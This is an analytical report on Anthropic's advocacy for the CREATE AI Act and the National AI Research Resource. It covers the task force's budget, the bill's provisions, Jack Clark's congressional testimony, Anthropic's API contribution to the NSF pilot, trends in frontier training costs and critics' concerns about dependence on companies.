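# Anthropic's support for the CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

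## The National AI Research Resource and the bill to make it permanent

The CREATE AI Act is a bill in the US Congress that would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models and training for researchers and educators outside the large technology companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has supported both the bill and the resource. Senator Cory Booker's office (2023) listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters in July 2023, but the company's main public acts of support came in 2024, when it joined a government pilot of the resource, argued for the resource before a House committee and signed a letter asking Congress to pass and fund the bill.

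### The access problem

Much current AI research needs a great deal of computing power ("compute") and data, and few organizations have enough of either. The NAIRR Task Force, a group of experts that Congress created to plan the resource, found in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) that both were concentrated in large companies, well-resourced universities and the national laboratories. It cited published estimates of the cost of training a language model: about $50,000 for one with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), $200,000 for 340 million, and $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

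Public funding was small by comparison. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic computer science, received $700 million for AI research in fiscal year 2023, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). The fact sheet contrasts that with the tens of billions of dollars a year that companies like Google and Meta spend on research and development. The companies' figure covers more than AI, so the comparison is a bit unfair, but the gap is wide by any measure.

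Rich universities are also short of computing resources. Georgia Tech spends around $200 million a year on AI-related research. Yet McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reported from a House hearing that one researcher at an AI institute there used up the institute's monthly ChatGPT budget of $1,000 in a day by switching to a more advanced model. So the shortage extends to paid use of existing models as well as time on supercomputers.

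The task force argued that limited access to computing drives talented people from universities to the few companies that can equip them, and that having a narrow group of researchers limits the range of ideas. It also expected wider access to help with auditing, testing and AI safety. Its evidence for economic harm is weaker. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new AI companies fell. A shortage of compute could explain that, but so could other factors.

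### From a commission's proposal to a $2.6 billion plan

The proposal for the NAIRR came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the government on AI and defense. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) describes the commission's decision to publish advice as it worked, partly because a final report in March 2021 would come too late for the 2020 budget and authorization cycle. Several former commissioners, including Eric Schmidt, later credited the commission with being the first to recommend the NAIRR.

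Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2020 to set up a task force on the idea. According to *The National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act*, by the law firm Mintz, Congress included her bill in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization.

That law created a task force to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for building and sustaining one. It did not create the NAIRR itself. NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the task force in June 2021. According to NSF, Congress divided its twelve expert seats equally among government, universities and private organizations. The task force asked for public comment in 2021 and 2022, and Anthropic responded both times.

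The final report, in January 2023, recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay the supercomputing centers, cloud companies, data repositories and other "resource providers" whose services would make up the NAIRR. Another $370 million would pay for an organization to run the system, and $30 million for outside evaluation. The task force wanted to spend the $2.25 billion in rounds of $750 million every two years, with each round of equipment lasting six years, so that part of the system would always be fairly new.

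Under the plan, the NAIRR would initially offer 48 to 60 million hours on machines with four graphics processors each, the chips that do most AI training. Capacity would then triple. The initial hours would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, they would give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem the size of training GPT-3.

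For its estimate, the task force assumed that a typical NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical academic user of advanced computers already did, with an allowance for growth. This is a sensible way to plan for broad access but a poor way to plan for work at the frontier. GPT-3 was more than two years old when the report appeared, and Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already announced models with roughly ten times as many parameters. The $2.6 billion would have let many more people do serious AI research, but not match the largest companies.

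### Executive Order 14110 and the pilot

The task force also offered Congress and the White House a quicker option, a pilot that could start while the full system was being built. NSF was working on a pilot by 2023, and Senator Heinrich's office expected it to begin operating in fiscal year 2024 if Congress funded it.

In Section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden then gave the director of NSF 90 days to launch a pilot consistent with the task force's recommendations (Federal Register, November 1, 2023). The pilot was to bring together computing, data, models and training from federal agencies and the private sector. Agencies that NSF picked as partners had 45 days to report what they could contribute. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024.

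An executive order cannot supply money because only Congress can. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of NSF told the House hearing that the agency was running the pilot on existing agency resources and in-kind contributions (goods and services rather than cash) from industry. Anthropic made one of these contributions. The pilot was planned to last two years.

An executive order also cannot make a program permanent, because the next president can withdraw it. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and an order on January 23 included a section on carrying out the revocation. The NAIRR pilot continued despite the revocation. The American Institute of Physics reported that Trump's AI Action Plan recommended "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations", and NSF has since invited proposals for an operations center to run the NAIRR for the long term.

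NSF can keep the NAIRR going without a statute because it has broad powers to fund research infrastructure. FedScoop (2025) therefore went too far in suggesting that the work needed legislation to continue. But NSF has no duty to continue it, and a later director, or a White House with other priorities, could shrink or close the NAIRR without asking Congress to repeal anything. When senators reintroduced the bill in April 2026, the pilot was still running "without permanent status", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*.

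### What the 2023 bill provides

Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, introduced the bill on July 27, 2023. Eshoo led a companion bill in the House. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) follows the task force's draft bill closely, in places almost word for word, but departs from it in some provisions.

NSF would have one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR. An NSF office with at least three full-time employees would oversee it. The office would hold a competition to choose a nongovernmental organization, the "Operating Entity", to run the user portal, coordinate the resources and train new users. If the operator did poorly in its annual review, the office would have to end the agreement and pick another operator. A subcommittee of federal agencies, under the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy,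 would approve the operating plan, request the budget and measure results.

The bill gives the NAIRR four goals:

- to spur innovation and advance safe, reliable and trustworthy AI research;
- to improve access for researchers and students, including groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering;
- to improve the country's capacity for AI research;
- to help with testing, benchmarking and evaluating the AI systems that companies and others build and use in the country.

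The task force had proposed four goals: innovation, diversity, capacity and trustworthy AI. The senators moved trustworthiness into the first goal and made testing a separate goal.

Researchers, educators and students could use the NAIRR if they were based in the United States and belonged to an American university, nonprofit, federal agency, federally funded research center, or small business with federal funding. The directors of NSF and the Office of Science and Technology Policy could add other categories. Employees of certain foreign governments, including China's and Russia's, could not take part. Use would be free up to a limit, and the operator could charge for use beyond it. Large AI developers fit none of the listed categories, so a company like Anthropic would normally be a supplier to the NAIRR.

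The NAIRR would have to offer at least four kinds of resource:

- **Compute.** On-site and cloud machines, an open-source software environment, and an application programming interface (API), which lets a user send requests to an AI model over the internet without holding a copy of it.
- **Data.** Curated datasets, repositories that follow common standards, and a commons where researchers can share data, code and models.
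- **Educational tools.** Teaching materials, technical training, user support and outreach.
- **Testbeds.** Environments in which researchers can measure and evaluate AI methods, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, plus a catalog of open testbeds.

The task force's draft required the compute to include at least one large supercomputer for machine learning. The senators dropped that requirement and added the API. This changes the emphasis, because researchers can train their own models on a supercomputer, while an API lets them study or apply someone else's. A company can also provide API access cheaply. The bill also has the NSF office set up a process for accepting in-kind contributions from federal agencies "or other entities", which would include companies.

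The bill goes further on safety than the draft did. Both call for reviewing applications and auditing research done on the NAIRR for safety and trustworthiness, as well as privacy and civil rights. The senators added a requirement that a "significant percentage" of each year's compute allotment go to projects that focus mainly on privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security, risk mitigation, trustworthiness or other topics in the public interest. Those projects would get priority when demand exceeded supply.

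This is a weak guarantee for AI safety research. The bill sets no figure for "significant", and the list is so broad that NSF could meet the requirement with privacy projects alone. The testing provisions are for researchers who want to evaluate systems, and do not require any company to submit a model.

### Authorization without a sum

Congress normally pays for a program in two steps. An *authorization* is a law that creates the program or permits spending on it. An *appropriation* is a law, usually one of the annual spending bills, that supplies the money. Authorizing laws often name an amount for each year, but this is only a limit, and appropriators can provide less or nothing.

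The CREATE AI Act is an authorization, but the 2023 bill authorizes no specific sum. The task force's draft included the usual funding clause, which authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028, or $2.64 billion in all. The senators left that clause out.

Senator Martin Heinrich's office said in a later edition of its fact sheet *CREATE AI Act of 2023* that NSF would fund the NAIRR through annual appropriations, within the $1 billion a year that the National AI Initiative Act had already authorized for the agency. Other agencies could contribute supercomputer time or data.

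But the $1 billion was itself only an authorization. The $700 million that NSF received for AI research in 2023 already had other uses. A NAIRR on the task force's scale would have cost $440 million a year, more than 60 percent of that amount. Without new appropriations, the NAIRR would have competed for funds with grants to the researchers it was meant to help.

The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that without appropriations, NSF would have to reallocate its own budget to operate the NAIRR, and that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap. The association attributed the 2025 bill's lack of a dollar figure to that year's budget climate, but the 2023 bill had no figure either, though it was written in an easier budget year.

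If Congress had passed the 2023 bill but appropriated nothing for it, NSF would still have had to open an office, staff it with three people and begin looking for an operator. It would not have had to give researchers any particular amount of compute, because the bill makes all four kinds of resource "subject to the availability of appropriations". Supporters who wanted the task force's $2.6 billion had to win it separately, through successive spending bills.

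## Anthropic's argument for a public research resource, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic made its most detailed proposal for the NAIRR in June 2022, little more than a year after the company was founded. In its response to the task force's interim report, Anthropic (2022) supported the plan but wanted it to be bigger and more specific. The company had already raised $700 million, mostly to build infrastructure for training large models, so it had a good idea of what such research cost.

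### The June 2022 submission

Anthropic recommended that the task force:

- write a concrete technical plan, ideally for a cluster of about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at a cost of roughly $4 billion for three years;
- name the agencies that would pay and the amounts, poll academic departments on their needs, and attach draft legislation;
- give most of the compute to a broad range of academics, but reserve around 30 percent for a few projects to build AI systems at industry scale, after an extra review of their possible effects on society;
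- host environments for testing AI systems, as well as a catalog of existing ones, and use the catalog to find gaps that researchers could fill;
- start with a minimal version (cloud access, datasets, the catalog and support engineers) that could still run at least one experiment with more than 100 chips training a single model.

The task force's final report, seven months later, contained both a budget and a draft bill. Other organizations had also commented, and there is no sign that Anthropic's advice was decisive. The task force budgeted $2.6 billion over six years, or $433 million a year, about a third of the roughly $1.3 billion a year that Anthropic's proposed cluster would have cost.

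The most distinctive of these ideas was the 30 percent share. Companies built nearly all the largest models and tightly controlled who could study them, so Anthropic wanted academics to be able to build equivalent systems and study those instead. It had made a similar case in a September 2021 letter, which appears in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). Anthropic proposed judging the NAIRR partly by whether academics could build models with as much compute and data as industry's, which would let them replicate the companies' work and so criticize it. According to the letter, Anthropic had several GPUs for each researcher, while academic labs sometimes had several researchers for each GPU.

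But the 2022 submission also described much cheaper research on models that had already been trained. Anthropic cited an estimate by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, that a study of bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 would need less than $100 of compute. Training GPT-3 had cost several million dollars, so studying a finished model could be tens of thousands of times cheaper than building one. Anthropic noted that the NAIRR could support thousands of researchers if their studies cost this little.

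### Compute and testbeds in the Senate testimony

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for a public research resource before the Senate commerce committee on September 29, 2022. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) accepted that industry would continue to develop the most capable models because companies were investing so much in training. He argued that universities needed compute "close to that found in industry" so that academics could help with "safety validation and analysis of cutting-edge systems". Academics had run most large-scale AI experiments in the 1960s and for decades afterwards, but companies now ran the vast majority. The compute used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s.

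Clark wanted to pair the NAIRR with testbeds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was due to build under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Some universities would train large systems on the NAIRR, and others would then use its compute to test how well those systems handled problems that industry often neglects, such as managing farms or responding to natural disasters. In Clark's medical example, an algorithm that works well in one hospital can perform very poorly in another with different imaging equipment and patients, so it makes sense for a nearby university to test it.

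Two of Clark's examples show the value of outside testing. Users of GPT-3 found that it could do basic computer programming, which its developers had not anticipated. *Gender Shades*, a study by outside researchers, found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition systems, and NIST later made its own face recognition tests sensitive to demographic differences. These are good arguments for testbeds but weaker ones for giving universities industry-scale compute, because in both cases the outsiders made their discovery by trying out a finished system.

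Clark's better argument for compute was about governance. Companies mostly decide in private which large experiments go ahead, who curates the training data and how to test the resulting system. With a NAIRR, researchers and officials could work on these questions in public, and perhaps learn what sensible regulation would look like.

### The argument before the House in 2024

Clark made the case again on February 6, 2024, to the House Science Committee. Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, said that Anthropic was "proud to have endorsed the CREATE AI Act". The argument for the NAIRR ran roughly as follows:

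1. AI may change society as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps starting within a decade. Government and academic researchers should therefore have a part in shaping it.
2. Universities can no longer afford to train frontier models. Before 2020 a large AI system cost between $10,000 and $100,000, which a university could raise in the normal way. Then research on "scaling laws" let developers predict how much performance they would get for a given amount of compute. Spending more became a safer bet, and costs rose to tens of millions of dollars.
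3. Companies can give researchers access to their models, but that is not enough, since access costs them money and staff time and they cannot tell which projects most deserve it.
4. Progress on hard technological problems is best when a broad and diverse set of people can work on them, including on uses of AI that companies may not prioritize.
5. So the federal government should fund infrastructure for developing AI "on par with (or near to) industry capabilities".

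The first premise is a forecast, but a person who doubts it could still accept the rest. The second and third are well supported, and the fourth is plausible. Together they make a good case for some public compute. They do not show that the government could afford to match industry's compute, and Clark did not say what that would cost. The closest figures in the testimony were the United Kingdom's commitment of £300 million to its own research resource and a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that Canada spend about $750 million on a large AI system.

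The aim had also become more ambitious. In 2022 Clark asked for academics to get close enough to the frontier to check what companies were doing. In 2024 he said the NAIRR should help them work "at the same scale as industry", which had become several times more expensive since 2022. Yet the bill Anthropic had endorsed did not require a large supercomputer.

Clark hoped that the NAIRR would do three things. First, it would help academics use industry's models by identifying the fields that would benefit, discussing access with companies and teaching researchers how to use the models well. Second, it would build enough public infrastructure for the government and universities to develop their own frontier systems. This infrastructure could also host openly available models and support a "legitimate third-party" for judging how safe a model was and how people might misuse it. Third, it would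 train scientists, so that they could learn to build very large AI systems without joining a company.

Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, asked the witnesses how the NAIRR could keep up with industry. According to McKenzie, Clark suggested spending part of the NAIRR's resources on "a small number of big-ticket projects each year," chosen by a consortium. This repeated the 2022 idea without specifying 30 percent. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed and pointed to a consortium that had matched urgent research with supercomputers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

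### Clark's cost forecast and later estimates

Clark based the cost figures on Anthropic's own work and research papers from across the industry, and said Anthropic had trained systems in every range up to 2023. The last column below shows the task force's $433 million a year divided by each cost.

| Period | Clark's cost for one frontier model | Models that $433 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
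| 2020 | $1–5 million | 86–433 |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10–20 million | 21–43 |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50–100 million | 4–8 |
| 2024 and 2025 (forecast) | Hundreds of millions | 2 at most |
| From late 2025 (forecast) | $1 billion | Less than half of one |

Clark hedged both forecasts, calling the first "not inconceivable" and the second "not beyond the realm of possibility". The first has held up for the most expensive models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Because that sum covers several models, it is consistent with the largest costing in the low hundreds of millions. Some leading models cost less. Willison (2025) reproduced a correction in which Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars"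 to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

The first billion-dollar training run seems to be arriving later than Clark thought it might. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI has separately projected that the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

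Accounting may explain some of the difference. The estimates in Poleg's chart include energy and the cost of hardware spread over its working life, but not staff. Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model, so counting them could nearly double some figures. Clark did not specify what the ranges included. The forecast was loose, so I would not read much into a miss of a year or so, and its general direction was right.

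### What the NAIRR's budget could buy

The table overstates what the NAIRR could train, because it assumes that the whole budget would go to training frontier models. Only $375 million a year was for computing and other resources. The 30 percent share Anthropic proposed would be about $112 million of that. In the 2021 letter to OSTP and NSF, the company suggested dividing such a share among ten or fewer projects. Ten equal projects would get $11 million each, enough to train a frontier model of 2021. A single project with the whole share could afford to train one from 2023.

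The final training run is also only a small part of what a company spends to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, ten times the cost of the final runs. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Universities could save some of this by copying methods that companies had already shown to work, but they would then remain behind the leading companies.

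The gap has grown much larger since Clark testified. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. The task force's annual budget for the entire NAIRR was the same amount. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or more than $100 million a day, though much of this presumably pays for running models for customers rather than for research. The NAIRR's annual budget would have covered about four days of that spending, and the larger NAIRR that Anthropic proposed in 2022 would have covered about twelve.

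Clark's second premise, that frontier costs were rising very fast, was correct. But the main problem with the 2024 argument is that the faster those costs rise, the less a fixed public budget can do to match them. A NAIRR on the task force's scale could have kept pace with one leading company in 2023, but would have fallen far behind within three years. According to McKenzie, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor of the House bill, told the hearing that OpenAI doubted the government could provide enough computing power for others to compete. Lofgren thought the government should try anyway. OpenAI was right to doubt this, although it had an obvious interest in that opinion.

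The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million, and the NAIRR could afford two such runs a year with money left over.

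A university with the same number of chips probably could not train two Claude models with them, because it would lack much of what makes the training efficient. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms rather than more compute. Companies find those algorithms through expensive experiments that aren't counted in the cost of a final training run, and they have good reason to keep the best algorithms secret.

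Studying existing models is a far more realistic aim. If a serious study now costs $100,000 of compute, a thousand times the 2022 estimate for GPT-3, $375 million would still pay for 3,750 of them a year. Researchers also need access to the models. They can run an open model on public machines and examine its internal workings, but with a closed model they can usually do only what the company allows. They could build or host older models instead, but new models can have new abilities, as GPT-3 did, so tests on a two-year-old model may miss important behavior in newer ones.

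Training scientists is affordable too. Anthropic's 2022 submission defined a large experiment as one with more than 100 chips working together. At $2 per chip per hour, 100 chips cost about $146,000 a month, so the NAIRR could pay for many such projects, and many students could learn on them. Some skills would still be hard to teach this way because, as Anthropic pointed out, infrastructure behaves differently at large scale. A NAIRR would also do little about salaries, which must be a large part of why people leave universities for AI companies.

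### Who benefits from public research

In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the NAIRR task force to recommend against building shared computing infrastructure. They argued that the NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from the large technology companies that already dominated AI, so public money meant for "democratizing" research would strengthen those companies and make them harder to regulate. They preferred to spend the money on scholarships for underrepresented students and on research into how AI affects society.

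They were criticizing the big cloud companies, not Anthropic. But Anthropic's letter from the day before had proposed very much what they feared, a marketplace where researchers would spend government-funded credits on computing from American cloud providers. Amazon and Google, two of the largest of these providers, later became major investors in Anthropic.

The critics were too confident that there was no alternative. All six of the computing resources that McKenzie listed for the start of the pilot belonged to national laboratories or university supercomputing centers, so public machines were an option for ordinary academic work. The objection is stronger for industry-scale training. In 2021, Anthropic suspected that existing supercomputers were harder to use than commercial clouds for frontier research, though it wanted the NAIRR to try both and to have cloud companies bid against each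 other. Trying harder to match industry would probably have sent more of the NAIRR's money to industry.

A narrower objection is that Anthropic itself benefits when academics find flaws in its models, students learn to use them and universities train people it might hire. Members of Congress had similar concerns at the 2024 hearing. According to CRA's *House Science Committee Examines How Federal Science Agencies Can Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Republicans asked why federal investment was needed, particularly by industry, and many Democrats wanted to be sure that the benefits would not go only to a select few companies.

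The best reply is that this is true of most public research. Universities have long trained people for industry, and a published result is as useful to Anthropic's competitors as to Anthropic. In 2021, the company asked for a significant portion of NAIRR research to be openly available. Some of its other requests could have hurt it commercially. It wanted the public to pay for systems that might rival its own, outsiders to test its models, and scientists to have good reasons to work elsewhere.

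I find this mostly convincing as a defense of having a NAIRR, but less convincing as a defense of the one Anthropic described. If the aim is for outsiders to check the most advanced models, the cheapest way is to give them access to models that companies have already built. Neither the 2022 submission nor Clark's testimony to either chamber proposed requiring companies to do this. In 2024 Clark wanted the NAIRR to have "an informed conversation about model access with the private sector", which would have left the decision with companies like Anthropic.

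## Anthropic's contribution to the pilot

NSF launched the NAIRR pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies on January 24, 2024, shortly before Clark testified to the House in February. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reports that Anthropic's contribution was API access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change.

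### The size of the gift

Anthropic has not publicly put a dollar value on this gift, and neither it nor NSF has announced which projects used it. By contrast, Nvidia and Microsoft confirmed the value of their contributions in Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* and Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), and FedScoop reported the value of OpenAI's using information from NSF.

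| Company | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cloud computing, software and support | $30 million over two years, $24 million of it computing |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to models and research tools | $20 million in credits |
| OpenAI | Model credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society | Up to $1 million |
| OpenAI | Model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions | Up to $250,000 |
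| Anthropic | API access to Claude for ten climate researchers | None published |

In the NSF presentation *Broadening Access to AI resources through the National AI Research Resource*, Geva (2024) put the total value of outside partners' gifts at about $80 million. Nvidia and Microsoft gave more than 60 percent of that.

Anthropic's share must have been tiny. To match OpenAI's $1.25 million, each of the ten researchers would have had to use $125,000 worth of Claude. In 2026, when Anthropic was far richer, it capped its own science grants at $50,000 in credits per project. Ten grants of that size would total $500,000, or about 0.6 percent of the $80 million.

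Climate was also a slightly odd choice. Anthropic's main argument for the NAIRR had been that outsiders should be able to check what AI companies build, and OpenAI's credits served that purpose more directly. But Clark told the House that Anthropic already gave free or subsidized access to outside researchers, mostly those working on safety. The climate offer therefore reached people Anthropic would probably have passed over otherwise, and it fitted one of the pilot's initial themes, environmental sustainability.

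The offer may have widened since. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) lists Anthropic as one of four companies providing finished models for pilot researchers to use. It mentions neither climate nor a limit of ten people, but it gives no terms for the other three companies either.

### Clark's launch statement

Clark said in NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, that the pilot would "play a critical role in the development of trustworthy AI". Clark did not mention the CREATE AI Act, which Anthropic had endorsed six months earlier. IBM's research director, Darío Gil, said in the same announcement that IBM had endorsed the bill and pushed for full funding of the NAIRR.

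I would not read much into Clark's silence on the bill. IBM was the only partner to mention it, and Clark praised both the bill and the pilot to the House two weeks later. Still, a company could give to the pilot without wanting Congress to make the NAIRR permanent, and the gift did not commit NSF or Congress to spend anything.

NSF hoped the pilot would lead to public money. It called the pilot a "proof of concept" that would "ignite the level of investment" needed for the full NAIRR.

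### What researchers can do with a model and with compute

*Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource*, another NSF presentation (Antypas, 2024), listed API access to closed models separately from computing, which supports quite different research.

A climate scientist might use Claude's API to read papers, write analysis code or sort through records, while a computer scientist could use it to measure how Claude behaves. Dahan and colleagues gave examples of both uses for the pilot, including research on how well language models write code and tests of existing models for capabilities, security and trust. None of this requires special hardware at the university.

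But a researcher can't use ordinary API access to build a new model or take an existing one apart. Several of the pilot's early projects needed to do one or the other:

- A Virginia Tech team was building LakeGPT, a general-purpose model for aquatic sciences.
- A Carnegie Mellon team wanted to train large models on private data that stays with its separate owners.
- A University of Utah team was asking whether language models remain accurate, robust and fair after compression, which makes them smaller and cheaper to run.

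Free access to Claude would have been of little use for the first two. The third required models that the team could compress itself, and Anthropic does not release copies of Claude.

Nvidia's gift was much better suited to such work. Nvidia gave each project at least four DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine normally has eight GPUs, so a project would have at least 32 working together. FedTech (2024) reported that the first offering was about 1,000 machine-months, enough for 250 projects of the minimum size.

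The largest gift to the pilot, a thousand machine-months, could support a great deal of academic research, but it was far short of the industry-scale computing that Clark wanted. It equals about 5.8 million chip-hours. On the assumptions used earlier for an Nvidia H100 chip, that is less than a tenth of what one training run of 10²⁶ calculations requires, and too little to train a frontier model of 2026.

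Compute cannot replace access to closed models, so Anthropic's kind of contribution was useful, and for some research it was necessary.

### The three costs of researcher access

If frontier AI is so expensive, why not just let the public benefit from what companies have already built? Clark raised this question before the House and called company access a "necessary but not sufficient" answer. Offering it has three costs:

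- **Money.** Anthropic pays for the computing behind every query, and it normally charges customers for the service. It was willing to give some of this away as a public benefit company, but other companies may not be.
- **Training.** Researchers usually need help to get good results from a model and to fix problems. In 2024 this took up the time of staff at what Clark called "a small startup".
- **Selection.** Anthropic favored safety research because it knew the field, and had added climate research for the pilot. It did not know whether these were the best uses of its models.

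The pilot has handled the selection of proposals fairly well. According to Dahan and colleagues, at least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to resources. NSF has also paid for some of the training. Bruch (2024) described an NSF grant to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help research groups set up and run their projects on Nvidia's donated cloud.

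Money is the harder problem, since a company can stop giving. By January 2026, three of the pilot's cloud offerings, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were "on pause". Dahan and colleagues gave no reason, but Nvidia's two-year commitment had ended. The pauses are better evidence for Clark's conclusion than the staff time, which a large company could easily spare.

Anthropic has since offered scientists far more support outside the pilot. According to *Claude Team plan for scientists*, its AI for Science program has supported hundreds of projects with research credits since 2025, and the company is also offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. But Anthropic chooses who gets the credits "in its sole discretion" (Anthropic, 2026), so this support does not address the selection problem that Clark described.

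### Dependence on the companies

Beyond its point about licensing infrastructure, the 2021 submission by the AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued more broadly that company money, computing and data had already drawn academic computer science toward the resource-intensive questions that companies favored. University researchers knew they depended on the companies but did not often say so openly. On this view, a national resource that relies on the same companies would make the dependence worse, even if it gave many more people access.

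Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, told FedScoop that the NAIRR would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". That doesn't describe the pilot's gifts very well, because the companies donated services rather than selling them to the government. But the companies may still benefit commercially. Nvidia said it would use insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology, and students who learn on one company's tools may keep using them. AI Now's Sarah Myers West was still skeptical after the pilot began. According to Marketplace (2024), critics worry that the government can't run such a program without partnerships that could be lucrative for Big Tech.

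The problem is most serious for people who study the companies themselves. Suppose a researcher uses donated credits to look for flaws in Claude and finds an embarrassing one. The researcher can follow it up only if Anthropic keeps the access open. Anthropic might never withdraw access over such a finding, but a researcher who worries that it could may pick a safer topic.

The pilot has rules to protect researchers' independence. Researchers must make their results openly available, and those who request only government-funded resources can have their proposals hidden from the companies. A reasonable amount of government-funded computing is available. By early 2026, five federally supported systems had a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100 or similar chips, though some of the pilot's machines also serve other NSF programs.

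I think this reply works well for computing but poorly for closed models. A team that wants to train its own model can avoid company gifts altogether. A team that wants to study Claude can't hide its proposal from Anthropic, because that option is limited to proposals for government-funded resources. The committee that matches projects to resources also includes a representative of every provider, so the companies have some say in who gets what.

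NSF could reduce researchers' dependence on companies by buying API access. At $50,000 per project, a hundred projects would cost $5 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a supercomputer. Researchers would no longer need donated access, but they would still have to follow the company's terms of service, and the company could still retire the model they were studying.

### Demand for the pilot

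The pilot attracted more good proposals than it could support. Antypas reported over 150 requests in the first call, which closed on March 1, 2024. NSF and the Department of Energy then chose 35 projects. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said 50 proposals had received positive reviews but the pilot did not yet have the resources for them.

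NSF had also asked researchers and teachers how they would use a NAIRR, and about 1,000 responded. The most common answer was to apply AI to another field, ahead of AI research. One university researcher wrote of computing, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models."

By late July 2024 the pilot had matched about 100 projects to resources, according to Geva. About 80 more applications were under review, and new ones were arriving at about 1.5 a day. Antypas noted in April that Congress had not appropriated anything for the NAIRR. Geva put NSF's request for fiscal year 2025 at $30 million, which is well under half the stated value of the partners' gifts.

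The pilot grew considerably after that. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it had served approximately 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. If applications had kept arriving at the 2024 rate, the pilot would have received nearly 1,400, and about two-thirds would have succeeded. This estimate is rough because the rate has probably changed. The number of projects also doesn't reflect some rationing, because the matching committee can give a team less than it asked for.

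Nine hundred teams is a respectable result for a pilot, but the task force had planned a much larger program that would serve at least 25,000 people from the start. There is also little public evidence of what the pilot's projects achieved with their resources.

### The operations center

NSF invited proposals for the operations center in September 2025. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award and would work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run the NAIRR's website, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, and train and support users. NSF also wants it to move the parts of the pilot that worked into a long-term national system.

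The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force's plan allowed about $62 million a year for running the NAIRR, almost nine times as much. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) mistakenly reported the award as $35 million a year.

The bigger difference is that the task force also budgeted for computing, data and other resources. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the $35 million is for operations, management and coordination, and the center cannot use it to fund research directly or acquire infrastructure. The machines and models will have to come from federal agencies, company gifts and other programs, such as the $100 million program for state and regional AI computing hubs that NSF announced in August 2026.

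## The bill in Congress and Anthropic's part in it, 2023 to 2026

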